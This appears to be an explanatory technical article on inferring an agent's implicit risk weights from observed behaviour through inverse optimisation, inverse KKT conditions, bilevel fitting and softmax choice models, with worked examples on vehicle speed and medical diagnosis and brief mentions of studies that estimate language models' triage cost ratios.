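# Inferring an agent's implicit risk weights from its observed behaviour

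## What it means to infer risk weights from behaviour

Inverse constrained optimisation is a family of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, or acts as though it were trying to achieve, from its choices and the limits it faced when making them. The agent can be a person, an animal, a company, a robot or a language model. Most agents worth studying have more than one concern. A driver wants to arrive soon and to avoid crashing. A triage nurse wants to catch every emergency and to keep people with a mild fever out of the emergency department. No choice serves both concerns fully, so every choice implies a rate of exchange between them, even if nobody wrote it down. A risk weight is a number for how much a unit of one kind of harm counts, relative to the agent's other concerns, in the objective that best explains the agent's behaviour.

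Several disciplines arrived at the idea separately. Control engineers call it inverse optimal control, computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, and operations researchers call it inverse optimisation. Their techniques differ, but all of them reverse the ordinary optimisation problem by starting with the behaviour and inferring the objective it optimises.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

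*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a survey of the field, defines the forward problem as finding the best decision given an objective and a set of constraints. The inverse problem is to find an objective, constraints, or both, under which a given decision would have been the best one or close to it. A navigation app solves a forward problem when it chooses a route based on how much a driver dislikes tolls and lost time. Inferring from a month of her routes how many extra minutes she will drive to avoid a toll is an inverse problem. The survey also covers electricity consumption and medical treatment. In the medical case, the aim is to recover the objective behind a clinician's treatment decisions.

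The inverse problem needs some structure, because "find an objective" is otherwise far too open a request. The usual structure is a weighted sum. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, write the objective for an action x as

θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x),

where each φ is a feature, meaning a measured quantity such as delay or the probability of a collision, and each θ is the weight that multiplies it. The analyst knows the features and not the weights. In biomechanics, as Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, point out, researchers already estimate the weights of a walking person's movement costs from motion-capture recordings.

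The analyst chooses the list of features and uses the observed behaviour only to estimate their weights. If a driver slows down because she enjoys the scenery, and scenery is not on the list, the method will attribute her slowness to one of the listed features.

### A vehicle that chooses its speed

A small example is enough to show the mechanics. A vehicle picks a speed v between 0, standing still, and 1, as fast as it can go. The first feature is delay, (1-v)²/2, which is zero at full speed and mounts as the vehicle slows. The second is danger, v²/2, which is zero at a standstill and mounts as the vehicle speeds up. The vehicle minimises

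(1-w)(1-v)²/2 + w·v²/2,

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is its risk weight.

We can solve the forward problem using the slope of this expression with respect to v, which is -(1-w)(1-v) + w·v and simplifies to v - (1-w). The slope is negative below v = 1-w and positive above it, so the expression is smallest at that speed. A vehicle with a risk weight of 0.2 drives at 0.8, and one with a risk weight of 0.9 drives at 0.1.

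Now suppose an observer sees the vehicle driving at 0.3 and does not know w. Solving the same equation for w gives w = 1 - 0.3 = 0.7, and no other value fits. With this weight, going slightly faster than 0.3 reduces delay at a weighted rate of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and adds danger at a weighted rate of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These cancel, so the vehicle has no reason to change speed. With a risk weight of 0.5, the gain would be 0.35 and the loss 0.15, so the vehicle would have sped up. The observed speed is where the vehicle stops accepting more danger to save time, and the features determine the rate at which danger trades against time at that speed.

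Real cases are harder because there are usually several weights to find and the agent's choices are inconsistent. Chan and colleagues divide the field by how methods handle this inconsistency. What they call classical methods require weights that make every observed decision exactly optimal. Data-driven methods allow for the possibility that no such weights exist, and look for the weights under which the decisions fall least short of optimal.

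### Limits on the choice

An agent's choices also depend on its circumstances, and a method that ignored those circumstances would treat every restriction as a preference. A constraint is a limit that the action must respect. The vehicle has two constraints, v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 1. A constraint is active when the chosen action is exactly at the limit, and slack otherwise. A choice is an interior solution if every constraint is slack, and a boundary solution if at least one is active. At a speed of 0.3, both of the vehicle's constraints are slack, so its choice is an interior solution.

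The calculation of w = 0.7 assumed that the choice was interior. A vehicle that drives at 0.3 because that is the speed limit could have any risk weight from 0 to 0.7.

Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. The multiplier is zero for a slack constraint. If the vehicle at 0.3 had a bigger engine that let it reach 1.1, it would still drive at 0.3 and be no better off. The legal limit on working hours has a positive multiplier for a delivery firm that would profit from every extra minute its drivers could work.

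The multiplier closely resembles a weight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an agent that maximises a reward while keeping some expected cost below a threshold. It then rewrites the problem so that the threshold is no longer a separate condition and the agent maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the multiplier. There, λ occupies the position a risk weight would. An agent that obeys a limit can therefore behave much like one that minds the harm. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general rules for an optimum under constraints, distinguish the two on paper by giving weights and multipliers separate places in one set of equations and inequalities.

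### Why only ratios of weights have meaning

The vehicle's two weights, 0.3 for delay and 0.7 for danger, add up to one only by convention. If the weights are any positive numbers, a for delay and b for danger, the best speed is v = a/(a+b). Weights of 3 and 7 therefore give the same speed as 0.3 and 0.7, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number changes every speed's score in the same proportion and leaves the ranking of speeds unchanged. The observed speed determines only the ratio b/a = (1-v)/v, which here is 7 to 3.

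The speed of 0.3 therefore cannot show whether the vehicle puts very large weights on both delay and danger or very small weights on both. Two vehicles that choose 0.3 give danger the same weight relative to delay, but it is meaningless to ask which gives danger more weight in absolute terms.

To get a single answer, the analyst has to normalise the weights by picking one representative from each family of equivalent weights. Ahmadi and colleagues use two conventions. One requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as in the vehicle example. The other requires their squares to sum to one, which leaves their signs free. Both conventions exclude the solution in which all the weights are zero, which would make every speed equally good and any behaviour optimal. The first also rules out an agent that seeks danger.

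A third option is to report only ratios. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied language models that had to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. From each model's choices, they estimated the implied penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Only the relative sizes of these penalties had meaning in their model of the choices, so they gave the second and third as multiples of the first.

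Even a ratio depends on the units of the features. If the analyst measures danger on a scale that doubles every figure, the inferred weights for the same vehicle at the same speed are in the ratio 7 to 6, and the normalised risk weight falls from 0.7 to about 0.54. A statement such as "this system weights danger at 0.7" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the units of danger and delay. The ratio is much easier to interpret when the features are counts of events, such as missed emergencies and false alarms.

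### Acting as if

A weight is implicit in an agent's behaviour if the agent chooses as if it were minimising an objective that includes that weight. The vehicle's software might contain the number 0.7, or it might just set the speed to 0.3 in a single line written by a programmer who never thought about danger. An observer who sees only that speed would infer a risk weight of 0.7 in both cases.

Economists have long read their theories this way. Expected utility theory says that people choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted value. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended it as an account of people's choices, whether or not anybody does the calculation. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* states that the theory does not require an agent to see herself as maximising expected utility, or even to have the concept. How much psychology can be left out is still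 disputed. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that preferring one thing to another is simply being disposed to choose it. Their critics answer that preferences are mental states that help cause choices, so they cannot be the same thing as the choices.

Some risk weight fits any single speed between 0 and 1, so an as-if claim can be tested only with a second observation under different conditions. Suppose ice triples the danger at every speed. A vehicle that trades danger against delay at 7 to 3 now minimises 0.3(1-v)²/2 + 0.7 × 3v²/2, and slows from 0.3 to 0.125. The vehicle with the single line of code continues at 0.3. Repeating the inverse calculation for that vehicle on the icy road gives a risk weight of about 0.44, which contradicts the 0.7 inferred on the dry road. Either the vehicle has not detected the ice, which would be a fact about its beliefs, or no single risk weight describes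 it. Yamin and colleagues include this kind of check in their method. They do not assume that a language model acts like a rational decision-maker, and they count how often its decisions match those implied by its stated probabilities and inferred costs.

### Origins of the field

The oldest source of this approach is economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to study consumers through what they buy. Someone who picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The budget is a constraint in the sense used above, and a purchase is informative only because of what else the budget allowed. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed when a finite record of prices and purchases is consistent with maximising some well-behaved utility function. Roughly, the record must contain no cycle in which a consumer reveals that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to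 A. The theorem provides a test that an agent can fail, which the as-if reading requires.

Rudolf Kalman introduced the problem to control theory in 1964. Engineers normally choose a measure of performance and then derive the control law (the rule that maps a machine's state to a command) that optimizes it. Kalman started with the control law and asked for all the measures of performance under which it would be optimal. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit Stephen Boyd and colleagues with extending it to the general linear-quadratic case thirty years later. Soon after 1964, researchers working under a NASA contract applied Kalman's question to people. They assumed that a human operator's actions were optimal under some measure of performance and tried to compute that measure.

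In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the version of the problem that computer scientists use, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs over time and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked this out for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent collects rewards as it moves between states, and its actions affect the odds of which state comes next. They described the set of all reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal, and found that the set is typically large. To choose from this set, they used a rule of thumb that favours a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Kalman had already asked for all the performance measures rather than just one, and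 the excess of answers has been the field's central difficulty ever since.

Operations research has its own tradition of inferring weights from behaviour, which Chan and colleagues trace to early 1990s work that estimated the costs of individual road segments from the routes people took as shortest.

### What the weights are for

Ng and Russell gave two reasons for wanting a reward function. One is for a machine to learn a skill from somebody who has it, and the other is to find out what a natural system is optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates the first with driving, because a good driver balances many aims at once and would have trouble writing down how she trades one against another. Designers who guess at such trade-offs can go badly wrong. In a textbook example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks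 up does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

A machine that learns the driver's weights can adapt to new conditions better than one that copies the driver's actions directly. On the icy road, it can solve the forward problem again and slow to 0.125, whereas a machine that has copied a speed of 0.3 still drives at 0.3. Liu and colleagues likewise criticise copying because it transfers poorly to surroundings that behave differently from those of the demonstration.

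*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, treats training language models on human data as an inverse reinforcement learning problem, with a neural network as the reward instead of a short list of weighted features. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to a small set of features. Their method compares expert answers with the model's own on these features and learns a reward that tells the two apart. Training against that reward improved the model, and a person can read the reward, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

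The second reason applies to an AI system whose priorities nobody chose. Training leaves a language model with preferences that are not written down anywhere, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats the model's outputs as demonstrations from which to reconstruct them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models which patients should go to the emergency department. A model given no instruction about priorities still has to trade missed emergencies against needless visits, and they express this trade-off as a cost ratio. At a ratio of ten, the model behaves as though one missed emergency were as bad as ten needless visits.

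Knowing the ratio helps to explain failures. A model that sends a dangerously ill patient home may have failed to recognise the emergency, or may have thought an emergency fairly likely but required too high a probability before referring the patient. Better medical knowledge would correct the first fault but do little for the second, which requires a change in the model's priorities. The study separated the two by asking each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another, without access to the model's internals. The ratios it recovered differed between models and shifted with the amount of reasoning a model did before answering. No single ratio is correct for every setting. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could reasonably want different ratios, and each needs an estimate of a model's ratio to tell whether the model suits it.

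## Computing the weights from the conditions for an optimum

The vehicle's risk weight came from setting the slope of the objective to zero at the best speed. The inverse KKT method extends this approach to several weights and to agents that face limits. It puts the observed action into the KKT conditions and solves for the weights. Englert, Vien and Toussaint developed the method in *Inverse KKT* (2017) so that robots could learn from demonstrations how to do tasks such as sliding a box, closing a drawer and opening a door.

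### From the Lagrangian to the weights

The analyst starts with the weighted sum of features and writes every limit on the action in the form g(x) ≤ 0. A speed limit of 0.3 becomes v - 0.3 ≤ 0. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each limit's expression times its Lagrange multiplier λ:

L = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x).

The best action under these limits satisfies four conditions:

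- Stationarity: the slope of L with respect to every component of the action is zero.
- Feasibility: the action respects every limit, so each g(x) is zero or less.
- Non-negative multipliers: each λ is zero or more, because a limit can hold an agent back but cannot push it.
- Complementary slackness: λ times g(x) is zero for each limit, so a slack limit has a multiplier of zero.

For a moving vehicle under a speed limit of 0.3, the stationarity condition is v - (1-w) + λ = 0. Substituting the observed speed leaves no unknowns in the feasibility condition, and complementary slackness sets the multiplier of every slack limit to zero. Only stationarity remains, and the method is fast because this condition is linear in the weights and multipliers, however complicated the features are.

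If the vehicle drives at 0.25, the limit is slack, so λ is zero and w is 0.75. If it drives at exactly 0.3, then λ = 0.7 - w, and the sign condition allows any w up to 0.7, as found earlier. Without the sign condition, a weight of 0.9 would also be allowed, with a multiplier of -0.2, even though a vehicle with that weight would have chosen to drive at 0.1.

Real actions rarely satisfy stationarity exactly. The amount by which an observed action misses zero is its residual, and the method picks the weights and multipliers that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. Suppose an observer records two trips on a road with no speed limit, at 0.28 and 0.34. Both are interior solutions, so the multipliers are zero and the residuals are

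0.28 - (1-w) = w - 0.72 and 0.34 - (1-w) = w - 0.66.

The sum of their squares is smallest halfway between 0.72 and 0.66, at w = 0.69. The residuals are then -0.03 and 0.03.

When there are many limits, Englert and colleagues save work by solving for the multipliers first. For any given weights, a formula gives the multipliers that make the residual smallest, and substituting it leaves an expression in the weights alone. The formula removes the part of the objective's slope that points into an active limit, leaving the improvement the agent could have made by moving along the limit. Their formula allows negative multipliers, but Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, impose the sign condition explicitly in their version.

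### Why the weights cannot all be zero

The calculation above had one unknown because the weights on delay and danger summed to one. With separate weights, a for delay and b for danger, the two residuals are -0.72a + 0.28b and -0.66a + 0.34b. Their squares sum to 0.0018 at a = 0.31 and b = 0.69, but to zero at a = b = 0. Halving both weights always cuts the sum to a quarter, so minimising it without a constraint on the weights shrinks them both to zero.

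Englert and colleagues therefore normalise the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The result is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly and in which every local minimum is also a global one.

Every way of normalising the weights gives the same ratio when the data fit exactly, but otherwise the choice affects the answer. If the observer fixes the delay weight at 1 and fits only the danger weight to the two trips, least squares gives 2.20, which corresponds to a w of 0.687 instead of 0.69. The discrepancy is tiny here but grows with the noise.

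### Trajectories

Most agents act over time, and each action restricts what they can do next. Suppose the vehicle starts from rest and changes its speed twice, by u₀ and then u₁, so that v₁ = u₀ and v₂ = v₁ + u₁. Its objective also penalises harsh acceleration by adding c·u²/2 for each change u. The two speed equations are the dynamics, and they enter the Lagrangian as equality constraints with multipliers ν₀ and ν₁, which can have either sign.

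Stationarity with respect to the changes gives ν₀ = c·u₀ and ν₁ = c·u₁. Stationarity with respect to the speeds gives

v₁ - (1-w) + ν₀ - ν₁ = 0 and v₂ - (1-w) + ν₁ = 0.

An observer who records speeds of 0.18 and 0.24 knows the changes in speed were 0.18 and 0.06. The equations become 0.18 - (1-w) + 0.12c = 0 and 0.24 - (1-w) + 0.06c = 0, and their only solution is c = 1 and w = 0.7. An observer who treated each speed as an independent choice would infer risk weights of 0.82 and 0.76, mistaking a dislike of hard acceleration for a dislike of danger.

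*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) sets up the problem in the same way for trajectories of any length. Stationarity becomes a regression in which a table of known slopes times a column of unknown weights and multipliers equals zero. Each limit adds another unknown at every time step, and there may be too few equations to determine them all. Complementary slackness reduces the number of unknowns by setting the multipliers of slack limits to zero.

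The number of weights can also become large. Englert and colleagues point out that ten features over 300 time steps would need 3,000 weights if each feature had a separate weight at each step. They usually share weights across steps or let them vary smoothly over time.

*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) applied the approach to three people manipulating one end of a passive mechanical object while a robot changed its position. A quadratic cost combined with limits on shoulder movement predicted their arm movements well, and the fitted models differed from person to person.

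### Bilevel fitting

Bilevel fitting compares predicted actions with observed ones, whereas inverse KKT compares slopes. An outer search proposes weights, an inner solver finds the best action under them, and the outer search then looks for weights whose predicted action is closer to the observed one. For the two trips, at speeds of 0.28 and 0.34, a candidate w predicts a speed of 1-w both times. The squared prediction error is smallest when the predicted speed is 0.31, so w is again 0.69.

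The inner problem is trivial for the vehicle, but for a human arm it is a whole trajectory optimisation that the computer has to repeat for every candidate set of weights. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) describes a choice between a slow bilevel process and a fast method that is sensitive to noise. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Inverse KKT has a polynomial-time algorithm when the data contain no noise and some set of weights explains them perfectly.

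Gradients reduce the number of candidates the outer search has to try. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (2026) describes how to get them by differentiating the KKT conditions of the inner problem, which gives a linear system for how the best action changes with the weights. For example, differentiating v - (1-w) = 0 shows that raising w by 0.01 lowers the vehicle's best speed by 0.01. An example in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) tunes the controller of an electric motor by using bilevel fitting to learn two weights from simulated expert runs, one on the size of the control signal and one on how fast the signal changes. The learned weights are then tested on a new 36-step run with a disturbance that is not given to the controller in advance.

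Bečanović and colleagues merge the two levels of bilevel fitting by searching for the weights and a predicted trajectory together. Their solver keeps the predicted trajectory as close as possible to the measured one and requires it to satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. Inverse KKT instead imposes those conditions on the noisy measurement, which cannot satisfy them. In simulated reaching movements of a two-joint arm, with five candidate costs such as joint torque and jerk, the merged method matched bilevel fitting in a fifteenth of the time and withstood very large amounts of noise.

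The merged problem is faster to solve than the bilevel one but not strictly equivalent to it, because the KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not always guarantee one. The method also omits all inequality constraints, on the grounds that people seldom move at the limits of their bodies. That assumption is reasonable for reaching movements but much less so for a vehicle on a road with a speed limit.

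Bečanović and colleagues also complain that users of inverse KKT rarely solve the forward problem again with the weights they recover. This check takes one forward solution per observation and would reveal weights that satisfy the slope conditions fairly well but predict the wrong behaviour.

### Why noise biases the inverse KKT estimate

The two methods agreed on the first two trips because the slope residual, v - (1-w), happens to equal the gap between the observed speed and the predicted one. On the icy road, where danger triples, the slope residual is v(1+2w) - (1-w), which is the gap between the observed and predicted speeds for that road multiplied by 1+2w.

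A vehicle with risk weight w = 0.7 drives at 0.125 on ice. Suppose a poor sensor reads 0.025 on half of its trips and 0.225 on the other half. The errors cancel in bilevel fitting, which returns 0.70. Inverse KKT returns 0.67, because it multiplies every residual by 1+2w, and lowering w shrinks that factor. The estimate is still 0.67 with ten thousand such trips instead of two.

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. Ordinary least squares allows for noise in the quantity being fitted but assumes that the numbers multiplying the unknowns are exact. In inverse KKT, those numbers come from the noisy recordings. Menner and Zeilinger proved that the estimate is biased even for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, and that without normalisation it is biased towards zero weights.

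Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, correct the bias by estimating the clean trajectory along with the weights. If the analyst can assume a form for the noise, such as a bell curve, they look for the trajectory and weights that are jointly most probable given the recordings. Otherwise, they look for the one trajectory that satisfies the KKT conditions and lies closest to all the recordings, re-estimating the size of the noise as they go. For the icy road, the second procedure replaces the scattered readings with 0.125 and solves for w, which gives 0.70.

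The approach was tested on three simulated systems with known weights, using the root-mean-square error of the estimates. With noise at 5% of the average control input, the error fell from 2.38 under inverse KKT to 0.57 for a mass on a spring, and from 3.20 to 0.29 for a simple model of a steered vehicle. In a model of blood glucose under insulin treatment, the error fell slightly at 5% noise, from 0.12 to 0.09, and more at 20%, from 0.24 to 0.12.

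With either procedure, the estimates converge on the true weights as recordings accumulate if the dynamics and limits are linear, the features are quadratic, the noise averages zero and the solver finds the global optimum. The last condition is hard to meet, and the nonlinear glucose model needed very careful tuning before the solver reached an acceptable answer. The approach also assumes that all the recordings are noisy copies of one optimal trajectory.

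### When noise hides which limits were active

Noise can cause a much larger error than a bias of 0.03 when the agent is at a limit. For example, suppose a vehicle with a risk weight of 0.2 would drive at 0.8, but a speed limit holds it to 0.3. If a sensor reads its speed as 0.29, the limit looks slack, so complementary slackness sets the limit's multiplier to zero. The inferred risk weight is then 0.71, which makes a reckless vehicle look cautious.

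This is the normal case because, as Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger point out, continuous noise has zero probability of leaving a recorded action exactly on a limit. Applied literally, complementary slackness then sets every multiplier to zero, and the method treats an agent that was at its limits as if it had none. Truncation, a simple repair, counts a limit as active whenever the recorded action reaches or exceeds it. This detects the active limit from a reading of 0.31 but not from the reading of 0.29.

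Menner and Zeilinger instead ask which combination of active limits makes the recordings most likely. Suppose the same vehicle also makes a trip on ice, where it would drive at 0.57 without the speed limit, which again holds it to 0.3. The sensor reads 0.31. If the limit was inactive on both trips, no single weight predicts speeds close to 0.29 on the dry road and 0.31 on the ice. If it was active on both, the predicted speed is 0.30 for each trip, within 0.01 of both readings. The comparison identifies the active limit but leaves a range of possible weights.

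Ten limits, each either active or slack, give 1,024 combinations, and each combination would need its own fit. To avoid most of that work, Menner and Zeilinger first fit the data with every limit slack. For each limit, they then compute the highest likelihood that any explanation with that limit active could reach, and discard the limit if this is lower than the likelihood of the first fit. They rank the remaining combinations by the same kind of upper bound, fit them in that order, and stop once the next bound is no higher than the likelihood of the best fit so far.

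They compared maximum likelihood with inverse KKT on one linear and one nonlinear system, running 1,000 trials at each combination of noise levels and scoring the weights by how well they reproduced the true actions. Errors rose with noise for every method, and fastest for inverse KKT. On the linear system, the median computing time was 0.148 seconds for inverse KKT and 1.19 seconds for maximum likelihood. A version that also estimated an uncertain starting state was the most accurate and took 3.07 seconds, which is fast enough for most offline analyses of an agent's behaviour.

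Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger avoid a yes-or-no decision about whether each limit constrained the agent by replacing the limit with a penalty in the objective. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to any violation. If it is steep enough, the best action is the same as under the hard limit, and with clean data the inferred weights are the same too. With noisy data, they average the penalty over the noise, so its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, passing one half at the limit, instead of jumping there. A reading of 0.29 under a limit of 0.3 therefore counts as partly constrained, to a degree that depends on how noisy the sensor is.

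The tests used ten recordings at a time, and each experiment was repeated ten times. The true weights lay between 3 and 10. The figures are average root-mean-square errors.

| System | Noise | Inverse KKT | Truncation | Softened penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
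| Steered vehicle | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Steered vehicle | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

At 0.01% noise, all three methods were almost exact. Truncation did slightly better than the softened penalty on the spring but failed on the pendulum. Only the softened penalty stayed usable on all three systems. It was also the most robust when the assumed length of the steered vehicle was wrong by up to 5%. At 5% noise, its error rose to 0.61, compared with 9.73 for truncation. The version of the method for noisy data requires linear limits, and in these simulations the analyst always had the right list of features. Errors on human or machine behaviour could be larger.

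### Limits inside a bilevel problem

Bilevel fitting doesn't require deciding whether a recorded action was at a limit, because the inner solver applies the limits to its own prediction. But limits can make the outer search difficult. Under a speed limit of 0.3, the vehicle's best speed is 0.3 for every risk weight w up to 0.7, and 1-w above that. The derivative of speed with respect to w is undefined at 0.7 and zero below it, so an outer search that starts at w = 0.5 has no slope to follow.

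Yu and Wang analyse this situation for box constraints, which keep each control between a lower and an upper bound at every moment. They assume linear dynamics, convex features and a penalty on control effort. Under these assumptions, each set of weights has exactly one best response, which changes at most in proportion to a small change in the weights. The response can still have kinks where a bound becomes active or slack.

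Their stability result does not need derivatives. If the mismatch between predicted and true behaviour grows at least as fast as the square of the error in the weights, then noise of size δ shifts the estimate by at most a constant times δ. The vehicle example violates this condition because changing w from 0.2 to 0.5 produces no mismatch.

Yu and Wang compute a solution by replacing the inner problem with its KKT conditions. Complementary slackness again causes difficulty, because it requires either the multiplier or the constraint's slack to be exactly zero. Scholtes relaxation smooths the problem by allowing their product to be at most a small number ε, then reduces ε towards zero. The limiting solution satisfies a fairly weak test of optimality, and only under an assumption about the multipliers that the user must check case by case. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no numerical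 tests.

A second relaxation allows the predicted action to be slightly worse than the best one. Yu and Wang prove that the relaxed problem's solutions approach those of the original as the allowance shrinks. *A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* (2026) bases an algorithm on this kind of relaxation, and warns that bilevel problems are not stable in general.

### Suboptimality, prediction and the source of the error

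Inverse KKT and bilevel fitting use different measures of how badly a set of weights explains an action. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) compares such measures and adds another, the suboptimality loss. Bilevel fitting minimises the prediction loss, which is the squared distance between the observed action and the nearest action that the weights predict. The suboptimality loss is the amount by which the observed action falls short of the best available one under the candidate weights.

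The risk weight estimated from the noisy trips on ice depends on the choice of loss. Prediction loss gives 0.70, which is the true weight, suboptimality loss gives 0.68, and the squared slopes of inverse KKT give 0.67. But minimising prediction loss is NP-hard even for linear objectives, while minimising suboptimality loss is a convex problem whenever the objective is a weighted sum of features. Suboptimality loss is also easier to interpret than a squared slope, because it measures how much worse the agent's choice was than the best available option.

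Suboptimality loss and prediction loss can differ widely when an agent is nearly indifferent. If two routes are almost equally good, a driver who takes the slightly worse one has a suboptimality loss close to zero, even if the routes are far apart. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that suboptimality loss is at least γ/2 times prediction loss, where γ measures how sharply the objective curves around its optimum. A small suboptimality loss therefore guarantees good predictions only if the objective is sharply curved.

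The right measure also depends on where the scatter in the data comes from. The trips at 0.28 and 0.34 could come from a vehicle that always drives at 0.31 and a sensor that is off by 0.03. The scatter is then measurement noise, and the observer should filter it out and predict 0.31. Or the sensor could be accurate and the vehicle could be settling for speeds close enough to its best. Economists call this bounded rationality, and an observer who wants to know what the vehicle will do next should predict the imperfect speeds.

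To allow for bounded rationality, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues ignore any shortfall up to a tolerance δ and penalise only the excess. If δ is unknown, they find the smallest value that explains every observation. At w = 0.69, each of the two trips falls short of the optimum by 0.03²/2 = 0.00045. This is the smallest tolerance that explains both trips, and 0.69 is the only weight that achieves it. An observer with reason to believe the vehicle tolerates shortfalls of up to 0.00125 would have to accept any weight from 0.67 to 0.71.

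The observer cannot tell from the recorded speeds alone which explanation is right, because both fit the same two numbers. Other information is needed, such as the sensor's accuracy. The tolerance is also a crude model of an imperfect agent, since it treats all shortfalls below δ alike and rules out larger ones, whereas a softmax model makes an action less probable the worse it is.

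## Computing the weights from inconsistent choices

A doctor who diagnoses one patient with an illness and sends home another with the same symptoms is not following any single set of weights exactly. One way to handle this is to look for the weights that make the observed mixture of choices most probable, rather than weights that make every choice optimal. This requires a formula that turns weights into choice probabilities.

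### The softmax formula

Suppose action a has an expected loss ℓ(a), the weighted sum of the harms it is likely to cause. Under softmax choice, the agent takes that action with probability

P(a) = exp(-ℓ(a)/β) / Σ exp(-ℓ(a′)/β),

where the sum runs over all the available actions and β is a positive number, the noise parameter. Only differences between losses matter, because adding the same amount to every loss multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

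The noise parameter β sets how large a difference in losses has to be before it shows in the agent's behaviour. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* show that the agent picks every action equally often as β grows without limit, whatever the losses, and always picks the best one as β shrinks to zero.

Economists usually justify the formula with a random utility model, which Yamin and colleagues adopted in their study of language models that diagnose, rule out or defer. Each action's loss has a part that the analyst can calculate and a part that she cannot see, such as the effect of a case detail that is missing from her data. The agent always picks the action with the lowest total loss, but its choices look random to the analyst because the hidden part varies from case to case. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided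 bell curve, the choice probabilities exactly match the softmax formula. The "noise" can therefore reflect factors the analyst failed to measure as well as carelessness by the agent.

### A diagnosis under uncertainty

An agent has to decide whether a patient has an illness. A false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative has a loss of 4 and a correct decision has no loss. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1-p and not diagnosing it has an expected loss of 4p. The agent's risk weights are the losses 1 and 4, and the features they multiply are the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative.

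A perfectly consistent agent diagnoses when 1-p is less than 4p, or when p exceeds 1/(1+4) = 0.2. In general, the threshold is the false-positive cost divided by the sum of the two costs. In the emergency triage study by Yamin and colleagues, a cost ratio of ten to one means sending a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds one in eleven.

At p = 0.3, the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for not diagnosing. The consistent agent would diagnose every such patient. With β = 1, the softmax agent diagnoses with probability

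exp(-0.7) / (exp(-0.7) + exp(-1.2)) = 0.62.

With β = 0.1 the figure is 99%, and with β = 10 it is 51%. It never falls below 50%, because noise makes the agent's choices less consistent without moving the threshold. At a probability of exactly 0.2, this agent chooses each option half the time for every value of β.

### From choice frequencies to the cost ratio

To run the calculation backwards, it helps to use log-odds, the logarithm of the number of diagnoses divided by the number of non-diagnoses. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

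log-odds of diagnosing = [c_FN·p - c_FP·(1-p)]/β,

where c_FN and c_FP are the costs of a false negative and a false positive. This is linear in the unknown costs.

Suppose an analyst sees the agent diagnose 62 out of 100 patients whose probability of illness is 0.3. The log-odds are ln(62/38) = 0.49. Even if she sets β to 1, she has only one equation for two unknowns, 0.3c_FN - 0.7c_FP = 0.49. It is satisfied by c_FN = 3.97 and c_FP = 1, a ratio of about 4, but also by c_FN = 13.3 and c_FP = 5, a ratio of about 2.7.

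She needs patients at a second probability. If the agent diagnoses 38 out of 100 patients at p = 0.1, the second equation is 0.1c_FN - 0.9c_FP = -0.49. The only solution is c_FP = 0.98 and c_FN = 3.92, a ratio of 4. (The costs are not exactly 1 and 4 because the counts are whole patients.)

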